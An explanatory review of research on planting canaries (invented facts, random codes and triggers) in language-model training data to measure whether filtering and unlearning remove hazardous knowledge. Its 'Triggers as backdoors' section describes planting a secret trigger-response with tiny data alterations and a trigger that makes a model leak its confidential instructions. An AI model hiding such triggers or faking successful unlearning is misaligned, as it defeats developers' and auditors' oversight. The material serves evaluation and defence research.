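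No text search can find some uses, because they arise only when the computer processes the proof and leave no name in the source text. Even the more careful search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses between files, though Takamatsu and colleagues don't know how many of those any text search would have missed.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A language model can hold a fact that no question brings out. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a score meant to detect such facts inside the model. It requires the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model that was never trained on the facts.

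A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its activity on to the next. The researchers run the original model on a question and its answer, but replace the activity of one layer with that of the unlearned model. If the original model still considers the correct answer about as probable as before, the unlearned model's activity must still carry the fact. They repeat this for each layer, and do the same with the reference model to see how far the probability drops when the fact is truly absent. The score for one fact is

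$$\frac{\sum_l d_l^{\,\text{ref}} \cdot \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0,\, d_l/d_l^{\,\text{ref}}\right)\right)}{\sum_l d_l^{\,\text{ref}}},$$

where $d_l$ is the drop in the answer's log-probability when layer $l$ comes from the unlearned model, and $d_l^{\,\text{ref}}$ the drop when it comes from the reference model. The sums include only layers where the reference model makes a noticeable difference. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that the unlearned model carries no more of it than the reference model does.

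Lee and colleagues checked the score on models trained without a known share of the facts. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.15 when 10 percent of the facts were unseen and 0.50 when 50 percent were unseen. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.10 and 0.46. The average score was therefore close to the share of unseen facts, as required for estimating survival.

They also repeated Dorna and colleagues' comparison with 20 tests. Their score distinguished models that had the facts from models that didn't with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.722 for ROUGE. The main drawback is that the reference model takes a lot of compute to train if the canaries were part of the pretraining data.

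Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for a different internal trace by training a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a question belonged to the forget set. The classifier could still tell after every major unlearning method they tried.

To measure how much had remained, they split the information about membership in the forget set into parts:

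$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{removed}} + I_{\text{residual}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{new}} + I_{\text{residual}}.$$

Here $Y$ indicates whether a question belonged to the forget set, $B$ is the original model's activity, and $U$ is the unlearned model's activity. $I(Y;B)$ and $I(Y;U)$ measure, in bits, how much information $B$ and $U$ each contain about $Y$. The residual part is the information about $Y$ that is present in both models. The researchers estimated it by training one classifier on each model and requiring the two classifiers to make the same predictions.

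For Llama with 8 billion parameters and TOFU's invented authors, the residual was 0.41 bits after the simplest unlearning method and 0.08 bits after RMU, compared with 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the forget set. Tests based on the models' outputs sometimes ranked the methods differently than the residual did. In Google's Gemma, SimNPO scored better than RMU on the output test, 0.73 to 0.56, but RMU left only 0.07 bits, about half as much as SimNPO.

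The classifiers' estimates also differ between individual facts. For a question about one invented author's popular book, the estimated probability that it belonged to the forget set fell from 0.95 before unlearning to 0.17 afterwards. For a question about another author's writing style, the probability fell only from 0.92 to 0.85.

These traces show that a model trained on a question, but not that it still holds the answer. However, Goel and colleagues found that models with more residual information were more vulnerable to attacks that restore unlearned facts, including attacks that use further training. All their models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the results may differ for facts learned in pretraining. Because their estimate of residual information is a lower bound, a high value is evidence that some remains, but a value near zero doesn't rule it out.

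## Do canaries behave like the knowledge they stand for?

Even a test that judged every canary correctly would only show how many canaries survived. To estimate how much real knowledge remains, a developer has to assume that real facts survive at the same rate, much as wildlife counts assume that marked and unmarked animals are equally likely to be caught. If a share $s$ of the canaries survives and real facts are $r$ times as likely to survive, the share of real facts that survives is $rs$, but the canary count gives no information about $r$. In the beekeeping example, 15 percent of the planted facts survived, so the figure for real facts would be 7.5 percent if $r$ were 0.5 and 45 percent if $r$ were 3.

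Small differences between canaries and real facts can multiply, because either survives only if it gets past the filter, the model learns it, and any later unlearning leaves it in place. If real facts were 1.5 times as likely as canaries to get through each stage, they would be $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, times as likely to survive overall. Researchers have measured several such differences, mostly while studying privacy or unlearning.

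### When the model sees the text

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Avi Schwarzschild, Om Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on tasks such as rewriting rough emails. Each canary paired a person's name and email address with a random four-digit code. They measured exposure, which can't exceed 13.29 for such codes.

In one test, the same 64 canaries appeared eight times each, either all in about the first fifth of training or all in the last fifth. Their median exposure was 3.26 when they appeared early and 6.80 when they appeared late. A typical code therefore ranked about 1,040th among the 10,000 candidates in the first case and about 90th in the second.

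But later isn't always better. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify questions from bank customers. They again planted canaries that each appeared eight times, and tried two learning rate schedules. The table gives the median exposure.

| Learning rate | Canaries in the first fifth | Canaries in the middle fifth | Canaries in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
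| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling during training | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

When the learning rate falls during training, the last texts barely change the model. Canaries planted in those texts scored 1.32, close to the median of 1 for codes that a model has never seen. In a model that processes images and text, two copies of a canary left a stronger trace when they appeared 125 training steps apart than when they appeared 16 steps apart, even when the second copy came in the same part of training.

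These results come from fine-tuning, but timing also matters in pretraining. Wei and colleagues trained six Hubble models with 1 billion parameters each, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Versions saved during training show that the model can forget such texts once they stop appearing in the training data. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run.

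Shkabrii and colleagues tested unlearning with random noise as a marker. They used 48 sequences from the last 10,000 of 100,000 pretraining steps because recent sequences leave the strongest trace. That choice makes sense for checking whether a method removes every trace, but a survival rate based on such canaries would only describe text the model saw recently.

A developer can largely avoid this problem by scattering the canaries at random among the real documents. If the real documents are concentrated in one phase of training, the canaries have to be concentrated there too. In O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment, for example, the final phase contained more scientific text than the main phase.

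Corpus size creates a similar difficulty, because the same number of copies left a weaker trace in the Hubble models trained on more text. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to protect sensitive data.

A larger corpus wouldn't necessarily dilute real knowledge the way it can dilute canaries. A corpus five times as large would normally contain about five times as many texts on beekeeping. If the developer kept the number of canary copies constant, canaries would make up a smaller share of the corpus, while the real facts would not. A canary survival rate from a small trial run might also be too high for the full run.

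### Which other canaries are present

In another experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the exposure of canaries that appeared four times each in the training data. Median exposure was 3.36 when every canary in the data appeared four times, but it reached the ceiling of 13.29 when the data also contained canaries repeated more or fewer times.

The two training runs differed in the total number of canary appearances as well as in the mix. A test with the image model isolated the effect better. The researchers kept a group of canaries unchanged, in the same positions, and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. Median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries that appeared once. For those that appeared twice, it rose from 9.97 to 14.29, the maximum in that test.

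The researchers leave open what causes this. The model may learn the canaries' shared format from the frequent ones, which would make the rare ones easier to learn. Whatever the cause, the survival rate would depend partly on how many canaries the developer planted and how often each appeared. Planting 200 invented facts about bees instead of 20 could raise their survival rate without changing what the model knows about real bees.

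Hubble's check for interference gives some reassurance about pretraining, but it compared different types of inserted text, not canaries of the same type.

### Whether the model needs to store the secret

In the OpenAI study, the text around the secret had the largest effect. In this kind of fine-tuning, each example has an input that the model reads and a response that it learns to produce. The response always contained the code. The input also contained it in some runs, but in others the researchers replaced it with the word "redacted". They always hid the code when testing for memorization.

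GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the input showed the code, but reached the ceiling by 16 appearances when it didn't. The image model's exposure was only 1.39 after 128 appearances with the code in view, but reached the ceiling after four appearances without it.

A model that can see the code only has to copy it. To confirm that the models had learned to copy, the researchers put a different code in the input after training. GPT-OSS-20B copied the new code every time, and the image model did so 91.2 percent of the time. The researchers also disguised the code in the input, for example by writing it in binary or as a list of fruits standing for digits. Exposure then generally fell between the two extremes, so the models memorized more when the code was harder to work out.

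Pretraining has no such division between input and response, so these numbers don't carry over, but the same principle might affect how canaries compare with real knowledge. A textbook chapter often states a fact that an informed reader could have predicted from the previous page, so the model may have little need to store it separately. A model can't use the rest of the page to predict a canary such as "the Tarrow hive has eleven frames". Canaries might therefore leave a stronger individual trace than real facts, many of which the model could still work out when asked.

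Schwarzschild and colleagues limit their claims to fine-tuning and to comparisons between conditions. They consider codes a plausible stand-in for social security numbers, but call it "a bigger leap" to assume that a model memorizes abstract facts about a person in the same way. They say it is an open question which canaries best represent natural records, and advise testers to check whether their conclusions hold for other plausible timings and mixes of canaries. A developer who planted canaries in several ways and got similar survival rates would have more reason to trust those rates, although they could all still differ from the survival rate of real knowledge.

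### Unusual text and shared templates

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) compared how unlearning affects canaries and ordinary text in the same model. They trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on English and German sentence pairs. They added canaries to the training data in the form of random ten-character strings, with 512 that appeared once, 512 that appeared 10 times and 512 that appeared 100 times. They also added ordinary sentence pairs in the same numbers, and trained a reference model without any of the added texts.

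The usual exposure score compares a canary with random strings of the same kind. That works less well for ordinary sentences, since some are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Baluta and colleagues therefore defined a generalized exposure that uses the reference model as a baseline. They first calculate how a model rates a text $x$ relative to $n$ comparison texts $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that it has not seen:

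$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(x)}{L(x)+L(r_j)}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on a text, which is lower the more probable the model considers it. If $x$ is about as probable as the comparison texts, $g$ is about one half, and if $x$ is more probable, $g$ is lower. The generalized exposure is then

$$\log g_{\text{reference}}(x) - \log g_{\text{unlearned}}(x).$$

The full definition averages $g$ over repeated training runs. A score of zero means the unlearned model rates the text the same as the reference model does, and a positive score means a trace of the text remains. If $g$ is 0.5 in the reference model and 0.25 in the unlearned one, the score is 1 with logarithms to base 2. A negative score means unlearning went too far and made the text less probable than it would be if the model had never seen it.

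The researchers then unlearned one set of 512 texts at a time by gradient ascent, which reverses normal training to make the texts less probable. One pass through the random strings left their average exposure still above 1 and hardly changed the quality of the model's translations. After one pass through the ordinary sentences, their exposure was at its minimum, but translation quality had dropped quickly. Unlearning unusual text thus took more steps but damaged the model less.

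If a developer applied the same number of unlearning steps to random-string canaries and ordinary text, the canaries would survive at a higher rate. That rate would overestimate how much knowledge of the subject remains in the model. The canaries would also make unlearning seem less damaging to the model's other abilities than it is, because removing them hardly affects anything else.

The explanation seems to be that unlearning a text also weakens the model's memory of similar texts. When Baluta and colleagues unlearned one group of sentences, exposure also fell for similar sentences elsewhere in the training data, but hardly changed for similar sentences the model had never seen. Unlearning some of the random strings had less effect on the others. The experiment used a small translation model and a simple unlearning method with no protection for other knowledge, so the difference could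 be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

Canaries that share a template can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an unlearning method look more effective than it is. Carlini and colleagues began every canary with the same words. Baluta and colleagues avoided this because a model might learn the pattern and store the canaries partly together. Unlearning one canary could then make the shared words less probable, which would make the other canaries less probable too.

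They warn of this but didn't test it. The spillover between Hubble's biographies, which all follow one template, is consistent with the warning. A developer who wrote all 200 bee facts in the form "the X hive has N frames" could see them disappear together while real facts in many different forms remained.

### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

The clearest evidence that planted and real facts can respond differently comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts or only makes them harder to access. They chose facts so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. After unlearning the whole set, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and asked it about the remaining 157. Retraining can't have taught the model those 157, so if it can answer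 questions about them again, unlearning didn't remove them.

They applied this to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with normal training on other text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost at most 5 percent of its score on the material it was supposed to keep.

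Three of the four sets contained facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, questions from school and university subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. It was at least 88 percent for all three methods on the pretrained facts. On the invented birthdays, it was still high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods.

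These rates include lucky guesses, because the questions had four choices. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent after retraining. If the original model got at least 90 percent right, a recovery rate of 35 percent could mean that nothing had come back. Guessing also inflates the 88 percent rate. If the original model scored 60 percent, the unlearned model would have returned to 52.8 percent, recovering only 79 percent of the original's margin above chance. The difference between real and invented facts remains very large.

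A developer who had used the birthdays as canaries would have concluded that gradient difference had removed nearly everything, when most of the real facts were still in the model. With RMU, the developer would have correctly concluded that real facts remained. Whether canaries are representative can therefore depend on the unlearning method, so a developer who had checked them against real facts under one method would have to check again for another.

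Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They checked that their test can recover invented facts that unlearning has hidden rather than removed. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, and retraining brought it back to 83 percent. This makes it more likely that the other methods had removed the birthdays in the main experiment. But Deeb and Roger tried only one set of invented facts and caution that others might behave differently.

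Later work on models that process images supports the same conclusion. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented people and landmarks that they had added by fine-tuning. They applied the same unlearning method and settings to both kinds. In both models they tested, accuracy on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly.

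Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. When facts were added by fine-tuning, going back to the model as it was before fine-tuning always removes them without losing anything else. For facts from pretraining, there is no such earlier model, and Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, successfully unlearning these facts must also remove some other knowledge. *PULSE* (2025), another test for such models, likewise points out that knowledge from pretraining may differ from the fine-tuned knowledge in earlier benchmarks in how hard it is to unlearn.

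A developer can remove the difference in training stage by planting canaries in the pretraining data, as Wei and colleagues did. It is still unclear whether invented facts learned in pretraining are as hard to unlearn as real ones, because neither Deeb and Roger nor Chew and colleagues compared the two within one pretraining run.

### Common and rare facts

Some real facts appear far more often than others in training data, and this affects unlearning as well as learning. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with some biographies appearing ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the rare biographies.

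In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20 percent for both groups, so unlearning seemed to have worked equally well. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography to continue, it supplied the unlearned detail about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but could still complete the biographies.

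The same pattern appeared with real facts. Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, and counted how often the subject and the answer of a question appeared close together in that data. For a question about a capital city, for example, they counted passages that mention both the country and the city. Facts in the frequent group appeared at least 100 times as often as facts in the rare group. The model forgot the rare facts faster and more completely.

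Canaries that appear only a few times would therefore make unlearning look too successful for the best-known facts in a subject. They could also make a filter look too effective for those facts, because a fact that appears in more documents is more likely to get past it. For real facts that appear in fewer documents than the canaries, the canaries would overstate how many got past the filter.

### Isolated facts and whole subjects

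In a real subject, people state the same fact in many ways, facts follow from one another, and some knowledge consists of skills. Repeating a planted fact as often as a real one doesn't reproduce these features.

A developer can partly imitate the variety of wording, and paraphrased biographies helped the larger Hubble model answer from a person's name alone. However, a model trained on paraphrases of test questions from school and university subjects failed to answer the original questions.

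Connections between facts are harder to imitate with canaries. A model that has lost the usual date of the first hive inspection might still work it out from the temperatures at which bees fly and the time when fruit trees flower. It couldn't work out an invented fact that nothing else implies, so the canaries would underestimate what the model can still answer. Connections could also make the canaries overestimate this. Baluta and colleagues found that unlearning some sentences weakened similar ones, so related real facts might disappear together while isolated canaries would not.

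Deeb and Roger chose facts that can't be inferred from each other, because their test wouldn't work otherwise. So even the real facts in their experiment are more like canaries in this respect than most knowledge is.

One result suggests that connections to other training texts don't always matter much. Wei and colleagues expected the Hubble models to memorize passages from popular books better than passages from obscure ones, because other training texts are more likely to discuss popular books. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one. But the tests measured memory of the exact text, and surrounding discussion may matter more for facts.

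Skills have no obvious counterpart among canaries. Nearly half of the cybersecurity questions in WMDP require reviewing program code or interpreting network data, which a model can learn to do from a large amount of harmless programming text. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from their version of WMDP, and explain that their method can't evaluate the unlearning of a capability such as coding. A trigger does plant a behavior, but a fixed response to a fixed pattern is much simpler than reading unfamiliar code. Even if a model lost every planted fact about a subject, it could still have most of the relevant skills.

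### Evidence that a stand-in can work

The main argument for canaries is that a developer can control many of these differences. Random insertion spreads the canaries over the whole training run. If the developer also randomizes the number of copies of each canary, as in Hubble, they can estimate a survival rate for each number of copies instead of a single overall rate.

Suppose 5 percent of invented facts with one copy survive, and 60 percent of those with 16 copies. The 5 percent figure is more relevant to a subject in which most facts appear once, and the 60 percent figure is more relevant to basic facts that every textbook repeats. Krishnan and colleagues' counts for OLMo show that researchers can estimate how common real facts are if they can search the training data. Such counts are rougher than the known number of copies of a canary, because two names can appear together without the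 text stating the fact.

Random assignment can't remove differences between invented facts and real ones, because nobody assigns facts at random to be real or invented. A developer needs to compare a canary with the material it represents to find out how much those differences matter.

Li and colleagues made one such comparison for WMDP. They tested two models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, on the public biology questions and on 122 biology questions they had kept private, before and after unlearning. Unlearning lowered both models' public scores nearly to chance, with the larger model's score falling from 76.3 to 30.9 percent. The scores on the private questions were similar at each stage. The public scores therefore tracked the more dangerous knowledge in the private questions, which is what a developer would want canaries to do.

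With 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by up to nine percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference but not a large one. It also covers only one unlearning method, which greatly reduced the models' scores on introductory virology, knowledge they were supposed to keep. A method this imprecise will probably lower scores on public and private questions together, whereas a more selective one might lower one score more than the other. Deeb and Roger's results also show that a low score after this kind of unlearning doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. Both sets of questions may have tracked what the models would answer while most of the underlying knowledge was still recoverable.

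WMDP is also a much closer stand-in than a set of canaries would be. Its private questions were written by the same process as the public ones, and both cover real biology that the models had learned from real texts in pretraining. The agreement between them shows that one part of a subject can stand for another. The nearest equivalent for invented facts is Deeb and Roger's comparison of random birthdays with real knowledge. The two agreed for one unlearning method and differed widely for the other two.

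## What harm can planting canaries do?

Canaries can do harm even if they give an accurate survival rate. A developer plants them by training a model on artificial text that is often repetitive and sometimes false, and the same model may later answer questions from the public.

### Lower model quality

Repeated text can make a model worse at predicting other text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. In one series, 90 percent of the tokens were unique text and 10 percent were copies of a small sample. When the sample was 0.1 percent of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text little better than a normal model with 340 million.

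Repeating the sample a few times or a very large number of times did little damage, but the range in between was harmful. The repeated text stayed at 10 percent of the training data, so more copies meant a smaller sample. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the worst cases the model can memorize the sample but uses up much of its capacity to do so.

Repeated training text harms some abilities more than average performance suggests. When 3 percent of the training text was repeated, the most harmful number of copies reduced a model's effective size by at most 15 percent, as measured on ordinary text. But on a test of copying a paragraph, some models did only as well as models with a third as many parameters trained without the repeated text.

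Hubble's planted texts made up at most 0.08 percent of the training data, and Wei and colleagues measured no loss of general ability. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed 1.8 percent of their training data with almost no effect on unrelated questions. Their model's error on held-out text was also almost the same as the original model's throughout training.

These results are reassuring, but they don't establish a safe limit. Hernandez and colleagues list no share below three percent, so their results don't show that smaller shares are harmless. A general test can also miss damage in one area, such as the Hubble models' worse results on questions about pronouns. A developer who plants canaries about biology would also need to test the model on ordinary biology.

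Planted canaries may do more harm to larger models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the harm from repeating data grows faster than the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models. That work repeats the whole training set, so its figures don't apply to a few planted documents, but it is a reason not to assume that Hubble's result for 8 billion parameters holds for a model many times that size.

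Fine-tuning uses much less training data, so canaries make up a larger share of it. Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 canaries ten times each, which replaced 6.4 percent of their Enron emails. The canaries made the emails the model generated less like real ones, and many copies of the more random canaries also made the model somewhat worse at predicting held-out emails. They used so many canaries to get clear measurements, and they note that a company might prefer fewer.

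Canaries don't necessarily prevent a model from learning its task. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, GPT-OSS-20B classified 56 percent of bank customers' questions correctly before fine-tuning. All 129 fine-tuned versions that the researchers kept classified at least 91 percent correctly.

A developer could avoid the damage by training two models and releasing the one without canaries. Mitchell and colleagues mention this option but recommend planting canaries in the final model, because the test then measures the model that people will use. Using one model also avoids a second training run, which would be very expensive for a large pretrained model.

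### False knowledge in answers

Training a model on an invented fact can change its answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts into training, one per experiment. One text stated that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, human skin and polluted water.

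The researchers call this priming. They measure it by how much more probable a word $w$ becomes after the beginnings of $n$ unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c_j)}.$$

Here $c_j$ is the beginning of a sentence, and the two probabilities are the ones the model assigns to the word before and after learning the text. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even when users wouldn't notice the change. If a word's probability rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the score would be 100, but the model would still rarely use the word.

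Sun and colleagues could predict priming from how surprising the word was in the inserted text. Priming usually followed if the model had given the word a probability below about one in 1,000 before training, and there was very little priming above that level. The pattern held in three model families and appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart.

The researchers reduced priming by adding explanations that led up to the surprising word in smaller steps. The median reduction was 75 percent in Google's PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two model families, and the models still learned the text. A developer could write canaries this way, but a more predictable answer would be harder to distinguish from a guess. The researchers also reduced priming in PaLM 2 by 96 percent by discarding the largest 8 percent of the parameter changes.

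The harm also depends on the kind of falsehood planted. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) taught a model the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. The model then also gave 79 for their running speed and the distance they travelled. Facts that contradicted what the model already knew had a much greater effect than mundane or randomly jumbled ones. A canary about an invented beehive should therefore do less harm than a false statement about real bees.

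Both studies exposed models to the inserted facts much more intensively than a developer would in pretraining. In most of Sun and colleagues' experiments, the text took one of the eight places in every training batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Hubble scattered at most 256 copies of a text over an entire training run. None of these studies measured how often thinly scattered canaries turn up in answers to ordinary users. Asking a model directly about a planted fact doesn't measure this either.

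Researchers published information about bixonimania, an invented disease that supposedly gives people sore, itchy eyes after too much time at a screen. Several popular chatbots then presented it as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* adds that chatbots can treat such information as true even when it is obviously wrong. This was not a controlled insertion, and the chatbots may have found the disease through a web search instead of learning it in training. But the case suggests that a canary in the form of medical or scientific advice could mislead people if it leaked.

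### Triggers as backdoors

A trigger raises a security problem that an invented fact does not, because anyone who discovers the trigger can set off the planted response. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training examples that make a model respond wrongly to a secret pattern but otherwise behave normally. Xue and colleagues explain that trigger-based checks of unlearning use the same technique for a different purpose. Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024) object in *TruVRF* that such checks are invasive and may make the model less secure.

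Planting a canary takes very little text. In *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues trained language models from scratch and taught them a secret response to a secret prompt by altering less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens. That would be less than 5 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data, and the changes did not lower the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

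The researchers developed the technique to let dataset owners tell whether someone had trained a model on their data. For a developer, the result means that a trigger need not reduce a model's general ability, so good benchmark scores can't rule out a hidden response. It also means that searching the training data for the response may not find it.

The harm a trigger could do depends mainly on what it makes the model do. An attacker gains little by setting off a trigger that only produces a meaningless phrase. One of Bordt and Pawelczyk's triggers made the model repeat the text it had been given, which in a commercial product could include confidential instructions. They were reproducing an earlier attack in a research model, and a developer who only wanted a canary could choose a harmless response. Even then, an outside inspector who found the response would have to work out whether the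 developer or an attacker had planted it.

Zhou and colleagues propose checking unlearning without planting anything. Their method measures how sensitive a model's parameters are to the data in question. To estimate how much data a company has unlearned, the tester trains several models on increasing amounts of that data and records how the sensitivity changes. On image datasets, the estimates were off by 4.8 to 8.2 percent.

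The method also works for data that is already public, where it is too late to add a trigger. But the tester needs the target data, which for a hazardous domain would again mean having the inventory that canaries are supposed to replace.

### Realism and safety

The most direct way to make canaries more representative is to make them more like the real hazardous material, but this could make the canaries themselves dangerous. A convincing document might need real technical background. An invented detail might also turn out to be correct, so an expert would have to check that it was wrong. Harmless canaries avoid these problems, but it is less clear how well their survival predicts the survival of the real material.

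Researchers have described the two sides of this tension separately. Li and colleagues kept truly sensitive material out of the WMDP questions because of safety concerns.

Research on unlearning describes the weakness of unrealistic markers. *SMS* (2025) points out that when a method changes a model without retraining it, triggers can show only whether the marked examples are gone, not whether the genuine ones are. *TAPE* (2025) makes the same argument and supports it with an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell to zero on examples with triggers but was still about 80 percent on the genuine examples it was supposed to have unlearned.

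That experiment shows that the two kinds of examples respond differently, but not that the genuine ones were still in the model. The model also got about 80 percent right on test data, so a classifier that had never seen the genuine examples might do just as well on them by generalizing from similar ones.

In privacy testing, Mitchell and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Unusual canaries are good for estimating the worst case, while canaries that resemble users' data are better for reassuring people that data "like theirs" is safe.

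How realistic canaries need to be depends on what they test. The first step of O'Brien and colleagues' filter only counts technical terms, so a harmless document with the right vocabulary would be enough to test it. A later classifier might score the same document quite differently from a hazardous one. Testing unlearning would be harder still, because the result can depend on how the planted facts relate to everything else the model has learned.

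### Synthetic canaries that people can inspect

In June 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a way to generate fairly realistic canaries without using the sensitive data. For their Enron experiment, they turned up the randomness of a language model's word choice and asked it to write emails of about 100 words that could have come from a large American energy company between 1998 and 2002. They suggested topics such as logistics and office politics, and asked for interesting details that would make each email unique.

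Making a canary requires only the general format of the private data, so no real person's message ends up in one. Developers can read the canaries while they work and plant many copies to see how repetition affects memorization. Repeating a real email instead would make the personal information in it easier to extract from the model.

Real emails held back from training did the least damage to the quality of the model's later text, and canaries that began with part of a real email also did well, but both require access to private messages. The synthetic canaries did more damage than these but less than strings of random tokens. Canaries written by a model with 1 billion parameters also worked for testing one with 12 billion, so the developer may not need the larger model to write them.

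Some of these advantages would carry over to a hazardous domain. Experts could read every canary before anyone planted it, and no one would have to copy real hazardous documents. But whoever wrote the prompt would have to specify text that resembles dangerous material without being dangerous, which is harder than specifying an office email. Mitchell and colleagues also chose their canaries to be easy to detect, not to survive at the same rate as real facts.

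### Canaries that do not stay secret

Canaries can spread beyond the model they were meant for. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the invented papers on bixonimania as genuine in a medical journal, which later retracted their article. Models trained on that article could learn about the disease without seeing the original papers, just as they can pick up the BIG-bench string from blog posts.

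A model can also pass canaries on through the text it generates. Mitchell and colleagues had their fine-tuned models generate 100,000 emails each and trained another model on the emails. From this second model, they could often tell which canaries the first had been trained on and reconstruct parts of some of them. If a developer trains later models on text from earlier ones, traces of old canaries may remain in the new models and make new tests harder to interpret.

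Publishing canaries lets other researchers check the results but makes the canaries less useful for later tests. Wei and colleagues published all of Hubble's planted texts and the number of copies of each. Anyone reusing them in another model would first have to search that model's training data for copies from the web.

Once a marker is known, someone can also remove it and leave the material it stands for. Deleting the canary string from a benchmark file doesn't delete the questions, and a developer could make a model forget a published list of invented facts without touching the real ones. Bouaziz and colleagues note that hidden canaries depend on the model reciting its training data, which companies try to prevent. A company that blocks recitation may, without intending to deceive anyone, make its canaries seem to disappear while the knowledge remains.

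Keeping the canaries secret until after the test reduces these risks, but if only the developer knows them, outsiders have to trust the developer's count. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a company can pass unlearning checks while keeping the information it was supposed to remove.
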